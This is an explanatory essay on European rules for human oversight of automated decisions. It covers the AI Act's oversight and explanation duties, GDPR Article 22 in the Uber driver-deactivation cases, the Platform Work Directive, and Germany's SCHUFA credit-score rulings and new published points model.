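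Overseeing a system catches different errors than deciding individual cases. Suppose the tool ranks 1,000 applications a month and wrongly puts 40 seasonal workers at the bottom. A supervisor who checks a random 5% of applications would see about two of these workers, and the other 38 would get no individual review. But two similar mistakes might be enough to reveal the fault, and correcting the income estimate would then help everyone affected.

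Suppose ten officers decide 100 applications each. Each officer would see about four of the seasonal workers and might correct all four errors without realising that colleagues were doing the same. All 40 people would get the right decision if the officers reached the bottom of the list, but the tool would make the same mistake the next month. A city that wants both kinds of protection needs officers with time for individual files and someone who reviews the errors from all the files together.

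### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14's rule on remote biometric identification comes closest to requiring a human decision in every case. It covers systems such as software that compares faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a border gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in their own passport.

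A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each recognises 60% of false matches and their errors are independent, 16% of false matches get past both, compared with 40% for one reviewer. However, both reviewers look at the same two faces, and the software tends to pick out people who look alike. If the same resemblances fool both reviewers, close to 40% of false matches still get through.

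The requirement for a second reviewer does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police pursuing a suspect, for example, may not have time to find a second reviewer. But the exemption also lets lawmakers remove this check in fields where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

### What the city must do

Under Article 26, the city, as deployer, must follow the firm's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the firm and the national authority. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

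"Authority" should rule out requiring officers to get a manager's permission to depart from the ranking but not to follow it. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each file, but the Act sets no maximum caseload and lets the city organise its own staff. The city must keep any of the tool's logs that it controls for at least six months, which is short for benefit disputes. If the hotel worker applies in November and finds a lawyer in June, the record of her ranking may be gone.

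The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty of providers and deployers, who previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to support this understanding, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee any specific level of it. The amendment did not change Article 26, so the people who oversee a high-risk system will still need proper training.

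Article 27 also requires the city, as a public body, to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe how the city will carry out human oversight but need not include evidence that the oversight works.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply to AI in critical infrastructure, or where other EU law already provides it.

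If an officer refuses the hotel worker after looking at the tool's estimate of her need, she can ask for an explanation under Article 86 and may discover the mistake about her summer wages. The article does not entitle her to a new decision or a hearing, so she would still have to appeal under national law.

Her position is worse if nobody ever reaches her file, because the city has only kept her waiting and she may have no decision to point to. A lawyer could argue that ranking her too low for this year's budget is in effect a decision, but the wording of Article 86 fits a refusal letter much better than a place in a queue.

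### Later dates and unfinished standards

Most of these rules do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said the delay was needed mainly because technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready.

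Many older systems get more time than that. If the firm puts its ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the firm and the city have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the tool's design changes significantly after the rules start. Private deployers have no such final date, so a bank could keep using an older credit-scoring system indefinitely without following the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The provider could also sell more copies of the same model to other banks. This gives firms a reason to bring systems to market before the deadline and then leave them unchanged, even if they have faults.

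The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so on a literal reading people have had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules defining that category do not apply until December 2027, so an applicant who relied on Article 86 today would have an uncertain case.

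A provider that follows an official harmonised technical standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they published the first standard, on quality management, that month and were still developing the rest.

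The German standards institute, DIN, published a draft of the standard on human oversight in August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. All three fit the idea of a person who supervises a system and steps in when needed. The draft also has sections on overloaded overseers and on testing for automation bias. If the final standard requires serious tests for this bias, it will go well beyond Article 14, which mentions awareness of it.

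### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the Act's treatment of automation bias. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for making people aware of the bias, but its causes lie partly in the context in which people use the system. A software firm can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot stop a city from giving each officer 80 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone can enforce a duty to make people aware. An officer who agrees with the system's ranking may be deferring to it or may have reached the same view independently, and the decision looks the same either way. They ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of relying on awareness.

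Article 26 partly addresses this, because an officer with 80 files a day arguably lacks the "necessary support". It also makes sense to put some duties on the provider, which designs the screen that every customer's staff will use. But the objection that awareness is not enough is sound, since the loan officer in the earlier example knows about the gap in the data and defers to the score anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. The draft standard's section on testing could be a step in that direction.

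### Should oversight have to prove itself first?

Ben Green makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. In a later experiment by the Commission's own researchers, professionals followed discriminatory recommendations about as often as fair ones.

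Green argues that ineffective oversight can be harmful because it legitimises bad tools. A city council that would not let software decide who gets housing benefit may accept the same software once officers are nominally in control. Oversight also lets the city blame an officer for the hotel worker's rank, even though managers chose the tool and set the caseload.

The AI Act is less vulnerable to this criticism than a policy that relies on reviewers alone, because it also requires providers to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve appropriate accuracy. Article 14 presents oversight partly as a way to deal with the risks that remain after these measures. The Act's duties fall on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual officer. This should make it harder for the city to blame an officer to a regulator, though the city could still do so in the press or in a disciplinary hearing.

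Under Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The city could do this in a trial, planting 200 wrongly ranked applications among the ordinary ones and counting how many the officers correct. At 15 minutes a file, the trial would take 50 hours of work. The city could run the same test with a simple published points table and with no ranking, then present the results to the council.

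There are reasonable objections to this. Officers who know about a trial may be more careful than usual, and a small town may have too few officers for a meaningful result. Delay also does harm, because officers who work without a tool make mistakes too and leave people waiting. There is also no obvious pass mark, so the council would have to decide whether, for example, correcting 60% of the planted errors is good enough.

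None of this justifies skipping the test. Small towns could share a trial, or the firm could run one for all its customers. The council could then compare the result with the error rate of officers who work without the tool. The EU could require these results in the Article 27 assessment, where the city already has to describe its oversight.

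## Ride-hailing drivers dismissed by software, and the European rule against fully automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring that a person decide each case than the newer AI Act, whose Article 14 has no such requirement. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It binds companies as well as public bodies and covers simple rule-based software that might not count as AI. Some of the most important disputes about it concern Uber, which closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud.

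### What Article 22 forbids

European data protection authorities treat Article 22 as a general ban on fully automated decisions that applies whether or not anyone objects, according to slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog. The article is worded as a right not to be subject to such decisions, which sounds like a right that people have to claim. Treating it as a ban helps a driver who doesn't know that software made the decision.

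A decision has a legal effect if, for example, it ends a contract or withdraws a benefit. "Similarly significant" decisions don't change a person's legal position but affect them about as much. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Authorities consider how far a decision changes a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes people. Deactivating a driver's Uber account easily qualifies, because it ends both the driver's contract and the income from the app. Giving one ride to another driver probably doesn't, though many such decisions together might.

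"Solely" is harder to interpret. If any human involvement were enough, a company could escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "confirm". The authorities' guidelines, last revised in 2018, therefore require involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a case note on the Uber and Ola rulings, points out that this involvement may not be merely symbolic. Under the guidelines, an analyst's review is not enough if the analyst sees only a fraud score or has no authority to clear the driver. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled, in a case about a German credit score, that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

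The ban does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

Neither of these exceptions fits the closing of a driver's account well. Under the guidelines, automation is not necessary for a contract if a less intrusive method would work, and a company that says its staff review every case has more or less admitted that human review would work. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when a driver who refuses cannot work.

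### Four closed accounts

Uber's fraud software applied dozens of rules to drivers' data. When it found signs of fraud, the case went to a risk team, and Uber closed the account only after two team members agreed, according to *March 2021*, a case summary from WageIndicator, a foundation that tracks wages and labour law. Under internal protocols, the staff had to analyse other facts as well as the software's information. On paper, this was a better safeguard than most of the arrangements described so far.

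Four drivers who lost their accounts this way went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber had told each of them that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case.

The lower court accepted that people had been meaningfully involved. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned this finding on 4 April 2023, as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court note, and ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber did not show that the manual investigations by its risk team in Kraków were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples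 or figures for drivers whose cases the team had settled after talking to them.

The fourth driver lost because the court found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened in the decision. Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and no one disputed this.

Uber had to show the court that its Kraków staff had not simply approved the software's results without thinking, and it could not. A company that wants to rely on human review therefore needs records of what its reviewers looked at, what they concluded and how often they cleared someone. Even good records can leave it unclear whether reviewers are deferring to the software. For example, the EDPS cites an audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

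It is easier to prove that a reviewer interviewed a driver than that the reviewer thought carefully about the case, but an interview is an imperfect sign of careful thought. A reviewer can listen to a driver and then do what the software suggests, while a conscientious reviewer might clear a driver using the trip records alone. Still, an interview can supply facts that the file lacks. If the software flags a driver for a long detour, the map shows the detour, but perhaps only the driver knows that the police had closed the road.

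As with biometric matches, a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers have the same incomplete file. The EDPS describes having the two judge the case without knowing each other's view, which at least reduces the influence of whoever decides first.

### What the drivers could find out

The drivers relied mainly on Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The court ruled on the same day in two related cases, one about how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and the other about Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Ola's British drivers wanted to know about its fraud probability scores, "earning profiles" and allocation of rides, according to the Ola entry in WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

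The court largely sided with the drivers. As Metikoš explains, it required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola argued that this would expose trade secrets, and Uber added that fraudsters could use the information to avoid detection. These concerns are legitimate, but the court rightly held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate. Uber could, for example, tell a driver that cancelled trips counted most against him without revealing how many cancellations trigger a fraud signal.

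In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers, from the United Kingdom and Portugal, the explanation they had won in court. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union behind the case, says that Uber had sent information only about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. The judge rejected Uber's renewed argument that the decisions had not been automated, and suggested that the company might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

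The fourth driver had no such claim because the Court of Appeal read the right to information about the logic as covering only decisions that fall under Article 22. Since the interview made the decision a human one, the driver also lost the right to learn how the software had contributed. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading. Article 15 requires the information "at least in those cases", which allows for other cases, and in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

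Metikoš has the better argument as a matter of policy. A person who decides with the help of a fraud score can be misled by it, and the driver needs to know about the score to show that it was wrong. Under the court's reading, a company also has a reason to add just enough human involvement to avoid explaining its software. The AI Act's right to an explanation should eventually help some people in this position.

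### Suspensions that nobody reviewed

The four drivers' case was about whether the reviewers did enough, while a later case concerned account suspensions without any reviewer. In 2020 the French human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch data protection authority took over the investigation and in August 2026 fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily blocked drivers on suspicion of fraud, or when it blocked them temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings.

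The violations took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped them and appealed against the fine, but no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Uber disputes some of the facts, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company says that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers can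 appeal.

The figure of 126 covers only one year out of about five and leaves out everyone blocked on suspicion of fraud, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The argument about brief suspensions is more serious, because Article 22 applies only if the effect is significant. A driver who normally earns €150 a day loses €750 in a five-day suspension, which could be the rent money. A court could reasonably treat a 20-minute block differently.

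Uber's software looked for drivers who took unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they did not mean to complete. Such fraud can continue while a case waits for review, so speed is the best reason for blocking an account automatically. But a company of Uber's size could keep staff on duty to review urgent cases within minutes.

In its advice of October 2024, the Dutch authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted software that only selects cases for review based on risk, when used to carry out or enforce rules, even without specific legislation. It required the organisation to first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and a person to then make a meaningful assessment. By the same logic, Uber's software could send a driver's file to the risk team while the driver kept working.

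A new collective action in the Netherlands would extend Article 22 to decisions that no person could realistically make. The foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaks the article's ban whenever its software sets drivers' pay or offers them rides. The foundation's experts provisionally estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour as a result, with an average loss of €7,508 a year, according to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. No court has ruled on these claims.

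Even if the estimate is right, having a person review each fare would be a poor remedy, because nobody can consider all the relevant data while a passenger waits. Someone could instead examine the pricing rules and their effect on drivers over several months, which is closer to the system oversight in the AI Act than to a human final decision.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted a stricter rule for drivers' accounts. The Platform Work Directive of October 2024 (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) covers companies that organise work through an app or website. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that is equally harmful. Software may still approve a new driver. The rule protects self-employed drivers as well as employees, and it has no exception for consent or for decisions that a contract makes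 necessary. Because it covers any suspension, a platform could no longer defend an automatic one by arguing that it was short.

The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems and to give those people the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers, and they must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

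Under the directive, a platform that closes a driver's account must give the driver written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The driver can discuss the decision with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform must reply to that request within two weeks. If the decision violated the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. These duties apply whether an automated system took the decision or only supported it. The driver whom Uber interviewed would therefore have been entitled to an explanation under the directive, despite losing under the GDPR.

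But the directive does not specify what a person must do for a decision to count as human. A platform could send 200 proposed suspensions a day to one employee, who would formally make every decision. A court would face much the same question as in the Uber case, though it could also ask whether the platform had hired enough people.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. But national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and Article 22 still applies.

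### What a real reviewer needs

The EDPS paper on human oversight expressly offers no legal interpretation, but its four conditions for effective oversight are useful for checking whether reviewers like Uber's Kraków analysts can do more than sign off on the software's recommendations. The right-hand column applies the conditions to a platform's risk team.

| Condition | What the risk team would need |
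|---|---|
| Means to intervene | A way to clear a driver and lift a block at once |
| Access to information | The trip records, the reason for the fraud signal and the driver's account of events |
| Agency | Freedom to disagree with the software without fear of the consequences |
| Fitting intentions | A real commitment to treating drivers fairly, and no targets that work against it |

People can have formal authority to override an algorithm but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

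The legal test hardly addresses one of the conditions, the reviewer's intentions. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of supposed welfare overpayments, staff had to check the automated debt notices. Their managers had set targets for the number of notices, and staff often let them through without proper review. A competent, fully authorised analyst who reads every document might satisfy the guidelines on Article 22 and still refuse too many people because of a weekly quota.

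Even without a quota, reviewers may favour their employer. In the European Commission experiment mentioned earlier, professionals in recruitment and lending tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A ride-hailing company bears much of the cost of undetected fraud, while most of the harm from a false accusation falls on the driver. Making the platform pay for wrongful suspensions would probably change reviewers' priorities more than additional ethics training.

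Airport security software checks whether screeners stay alert by inserting fake images of weapons and other threats into luggage scans at unpredictable moments, then telling the screeners whether they spotted each one. A platform could likewise make the planted-file test suggested for the housing office a permanent part of its reviewers' work, though it would first need to be sure that the drivers in the planted files were innocent. The EDPS also describes Laux's proposal that organisations publish the results of such tests. Those results would have been far better evidence for Uber than a description of its protocols.

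### Looser rules in Britain, and perhaps in the EU

Many of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked in the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR as domestic law after Brexit. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22. The new rules generally let an organisation make significant decisions by software alone, although tight restrictions remain where it uses sensitive data. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

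Under these rules, a British platform could let software close an account and have a person review the decision only if the driver complained. Drivers who don't complain would get no review, and even one who wins after three weeks may have lost three weeks' income. The advantage for the platform is that its staff can concentrate on disputed cases and perhaps spend more time on each.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts the regulators' idea into law but does little to define it. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

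The British data protection regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, is more specific. It says reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh each recommendation, consider all the available input data and additional factors, and not routinely follow the system. The Kraków team would probably have had as much trouble proving to a British judge that it met this standard as it had in Amsterdam. The consequence would be smaller, though, because fully automated decisions are now usually lawful in Britain if the safeguards are in place.

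The EU may loosen its own rule as well. In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. The three exceptions and the right to human intervention would stay. But a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the same decision. This would remove the strongest argument against using that exception for decisions about drivers' accounts, which is that Uber had staff who could make those decisions.

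The Commission presents the change as a clarification that would give businesses more legal certainty. It would make the rule easier to apply, because any alternative to automation can now lead to a dispute over whether automation is "necessary". It would also weaken protection wherever a company can describe its automated refusals as part of handling a contract. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The Platform Work Directive would still require a person to make the decision to close a driver's account, but no equivalent EU rule requires a person to make the decision to refuse a loan.

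## Germany's SCHUFA credit score and the case for a simple published model

In July 2018 a woman in Germany applied for a €5,000 loan from easyCredit, a brand of TeamBank. She had no missed payments on record and had kept up with her mortgage payments. The bank obtained a credit score of 85.96% for her, classed it as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

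The score came from SCHUFA, a private company that holds data on about 68 million people in Germany and sells scores to banks, phone companies and shops. The woman asked SCHUFA to tell her what it had stored about her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The bank could not have explained the score either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

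She complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse. It sided with SCHUFA, and she challenged its decision in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be a fully automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids.

### Why the score counted as a decision

In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges checked the article's three conditions: a decision, full automation, and a legal or similarly significant effect.

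The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision may include "a measure", so the judges read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. The score clearly met the second condition, because software produces it by profiling people. For the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The score therefore significantly affects the applicant, even if the bank issues the refusal.

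The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score to the applicant, because it had made no decision. The bank would not have the information to explain it either. Companies could therefore get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

The result depended on the finding about refusals. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, it was less clear that a score is a decision than that the other conditions were met, and the CJEU settled the point using the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. If that court had found that banks often lend to people with low scores, the answer would probably have been different.

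If a clerk at one bank formally decides every application but refuses 97 of every 100 people whose score is below a certain line, SCHUFA has already made an automated decision about them. If a clerk at a second bank reads the payslips of 100 similar people and lends to 40 of them, the same score is probably only one input to a human decision. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use the score.

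Where Article 22 applies, producing the score is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as authorisation by law. The CJEU also confirmed the data protection authorities' view that the article is a general ban. *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, extends the ruling's reasoning to AI generally, since many organisations buy recommendations from a supplier and have their own staff sign the result.

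### SCHUFA's reply and the German courts

SCHUFA welcomed the judgment. The news site Aussiedlerbote reported that SCHUFA's customers had told the company the score was important to them but "generally not the only decisive factor". That can be true even if a poor score alone rules an applicant out, because a bank that requires both a good score and a steady income has two decisive factors.

German courts have since disagreed about who must prove what, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score determines lenders' decisions unless SCHUFA shows otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000. The Bamberg court called the score a clearly determining criterion even if it was not the only reason for a refusal. The Leipzig court required only an abstract risk that the score would be decisive.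 SCHUFA said it would appeal all three rulings. Logan reports in *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that a court in Bremen also awarded €1,000 to a man who could not get rental or insurance contracts.

The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich require specific proof that the score determined the refusal, and they have dismissed claims that lacked it. They point out that the CJEU created no general presumption, and that under German lending rules banks must also consider things such as income and assets.

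The higher courts have read the CJEU correctly, but they ask applicants for evidence that only the bank and SCHUFA hold. The Amsterdam court instead put the burden of providing evidence on Uber. A German court could similarly ask a bank how many applicants with low scores it accepted last year.

PayTechLaw recommends that banks wanting to stay outside Article 22 use the score only as a supporting factor in their assessment and record how much weight it carried. A rule of always refusing applicants with low scores is the riskiest practice.

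The German parliament has tried to reduce the uncertainty by giving scoring its own legal basis. The Wiesbaden judges had doubted that the old law was enough, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production. The Bundestag passed the replacement, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, on 17 April 2026, to apply from that November. If the new section satisfies EU law, SCHUFA can lawfully produce even a decisive score. The dispute would then be about the safeguards, such as the right to contest the result.

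### What an explanation must contain

A person can hardly contest a score without knowing how it was produced. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on this in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

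With this guidance, the Wiesbaden court decided the easyCredit case on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. PPC Land reports that TeamBank had called the score one factor among many. The court found that the bank relied on the score enough, because it requested the score for every application and used a version built specially for its easyCredit customers.

SCHUFA must tell the woman which kinds of data it used, why they help predict whether people repay, and whether data about her neighbourhood played a part. It must rank the factors from most to least influential and explain how changes in her data would alter the score. It must also explain why 85.96% counts as high risk, which is not obvious to someone used to school marks. SCHUFA may keep its formulas, exact coefficients and comparison groups secret.

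The ruling requires the Hessian authority to enforce these duties but lets it choose how, and the court allowed appeals. The court also noted that SCHUFA had by then announced a fully public score, which made the claim of secrecy hard to accept.

### Twelve criteria and 999 points

SCHUFA launched its new score on 17 March 2026. According to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, it uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points. The new score is an additive points model, in which each criterion earns points and the score is their sum. Jäger's *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (2026) lists the range for each criterion. The maximums add up to 999, and the lowest possible score is 100.

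Statisticians usually build such a table from the records of past customers. They fit a logistic regression, a formula in which each fact about a person raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds of repayment. They then rescale and round the weights into points. Adding a fixed number of points therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If 50 points doubled the odds, 100 points would quadruple them.

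The table below applies the published points to an imaginary nurse who moved to Leipzig for a permanent job five months ago. She has had the same bank account, with an overdraft, for ten years.

| Criterion | Possible points | The nurse | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 10 years | 49 |
| Oldest credit card | 0–81 | No card | 24 |
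| Time at current address | 0–94 | 5 months | 0 |
| Newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | None | 36 |
| Enquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | One | 82 |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Record on instalment loans | 0–19 | No loan | 9 |
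| Property loan or guarantee | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **700** |

Suppose she had overlooked a phone bill from her old address. After at least two written reminders, the phone company could report the debt to SCHUFA. While the debt is unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells lenders that there is a payment problem. Once she paid, she would get 100 points for the first criterion instead of 264, so her total would be 536. If nothing else changed, it would be 571 after one year and 588 after two, and return to 700 when SCHUFA deleted the entry after three.

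She can also work out how a financial decision would affect her score. If she took out her first credit card, she would lose the 24 points that SCHUFA gives people without one, because a card less than six months old gets no points. She would lose another 38 points for the bank's enquiry. Her score would fall to 638 even though she had done nothing wrong.

The explanation that the Wiesbaden court demanded follows almost directly from the table. The nurse is 299 points short of the maximum. The recent move accounts for 94 of them, the lack of an old credit card for 57 and the lack of a property loan for 55. Outsiders can also use the table to check SCHUFA's statements. SCHUFA says enquiries now make up around 20% of the score, down from 40% in the old score for banks. The two rows on enquiries add up to 216 of 999 points, or about 22%.

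However, she can't tell from the table whether she will get a loan, because each lender chooses its own cut-off and may add other criteria. The lender may also still use an old score. About a quarter of the companies that bought the old scores had switched by March 2026, and the old ones remain available until the end of 2028. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, whom Jäger interviewed, objects that people can't tell which score a company is using in the meantime. SCHUFA calls its product the world's first completely transparent credit score, which may be fair for the score but not yet for the decisions that depend on it.

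### Complaints and accuracy

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) analyses complaints that people brought to German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. The centres' federation, vzbv, selected striking cases and warns that they show nothing about how common such problems are.

Several people said their rating had dropped when the system changed, although their finances had not worsened. One man with more than €300,000 in available cash and no debts had a score of 695. The table has no row for income or savings, so his cash did not count towards his score. Others asked SCHUFA for reasons and got only general information or no answer.

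An error can survive even in a readable model. One man complained that SCHUFA had the wrong length of time for his current address, which is worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he supplied an official certificate of residence, which he would have had to pay for. The published points let him see how much the entry could affect his score, but he would still have had to spend time and money to correct it. vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* proposes requiring credit agencies to tell people whenever a company reports a payment problem, so that they can dispute it before they lose a contract because of it.

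There is less evidence on whether the new score predicts well. SCHUFA says the score's accuracy remains high and that tests by its business customers confirm this, but Huertas gives no figures from these tests. SCHUFA also reports that 83% of people stay in the same rating class, while 9% move up and 8% move down.

These percentages show that twelve criteria sort most people much as about 250 data points did, but not that either score is right. Each class covers a range of scores, so a person's score can change a lot without changing their class, and 8% of 68 million people is more than five million. Lenders also never learn whether the people they refuse would have repaid, so if refusing an applicant like the woman who wanted €5,000 was a mistake, the statistics don't record it.

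The new score may also have lost more accuracy for some lenders than for others. It replaces six scores for different industries, and TeamBank had wanted its own version because easyCredit attracts riskier customers. Huertas suggests that firms check whether the new score is good enough for them or they need additional data and models of their own. If many banks add a secret model to the published one, applicants will see only the less important part of the calculation.

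### Rudin's case for readable models

The best-known argument for using simple models in decisions like these is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She calls a model a black box if people can't understand it, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing SCHUFA's old score would have ended the secrecy, but few applicants could have followed how it used 250 data points.

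Rudin mainly criticizes post-hoc explanations. An explanation can't fully match the original model, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with a bank's black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which ones. If the nurse learns that her recent move was the main reason for a refusal, she might wait a year and apply again, only to find that the refusal had depended on something else. A points table avoids this problem because it shows the actual calculation.

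She also argues that a readable model need not be less accurate. When the columns of a dataset have clear meanings, such as the number of late payments, she finds that simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well. She reasons that such data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that at least one of them is likely to be simple.

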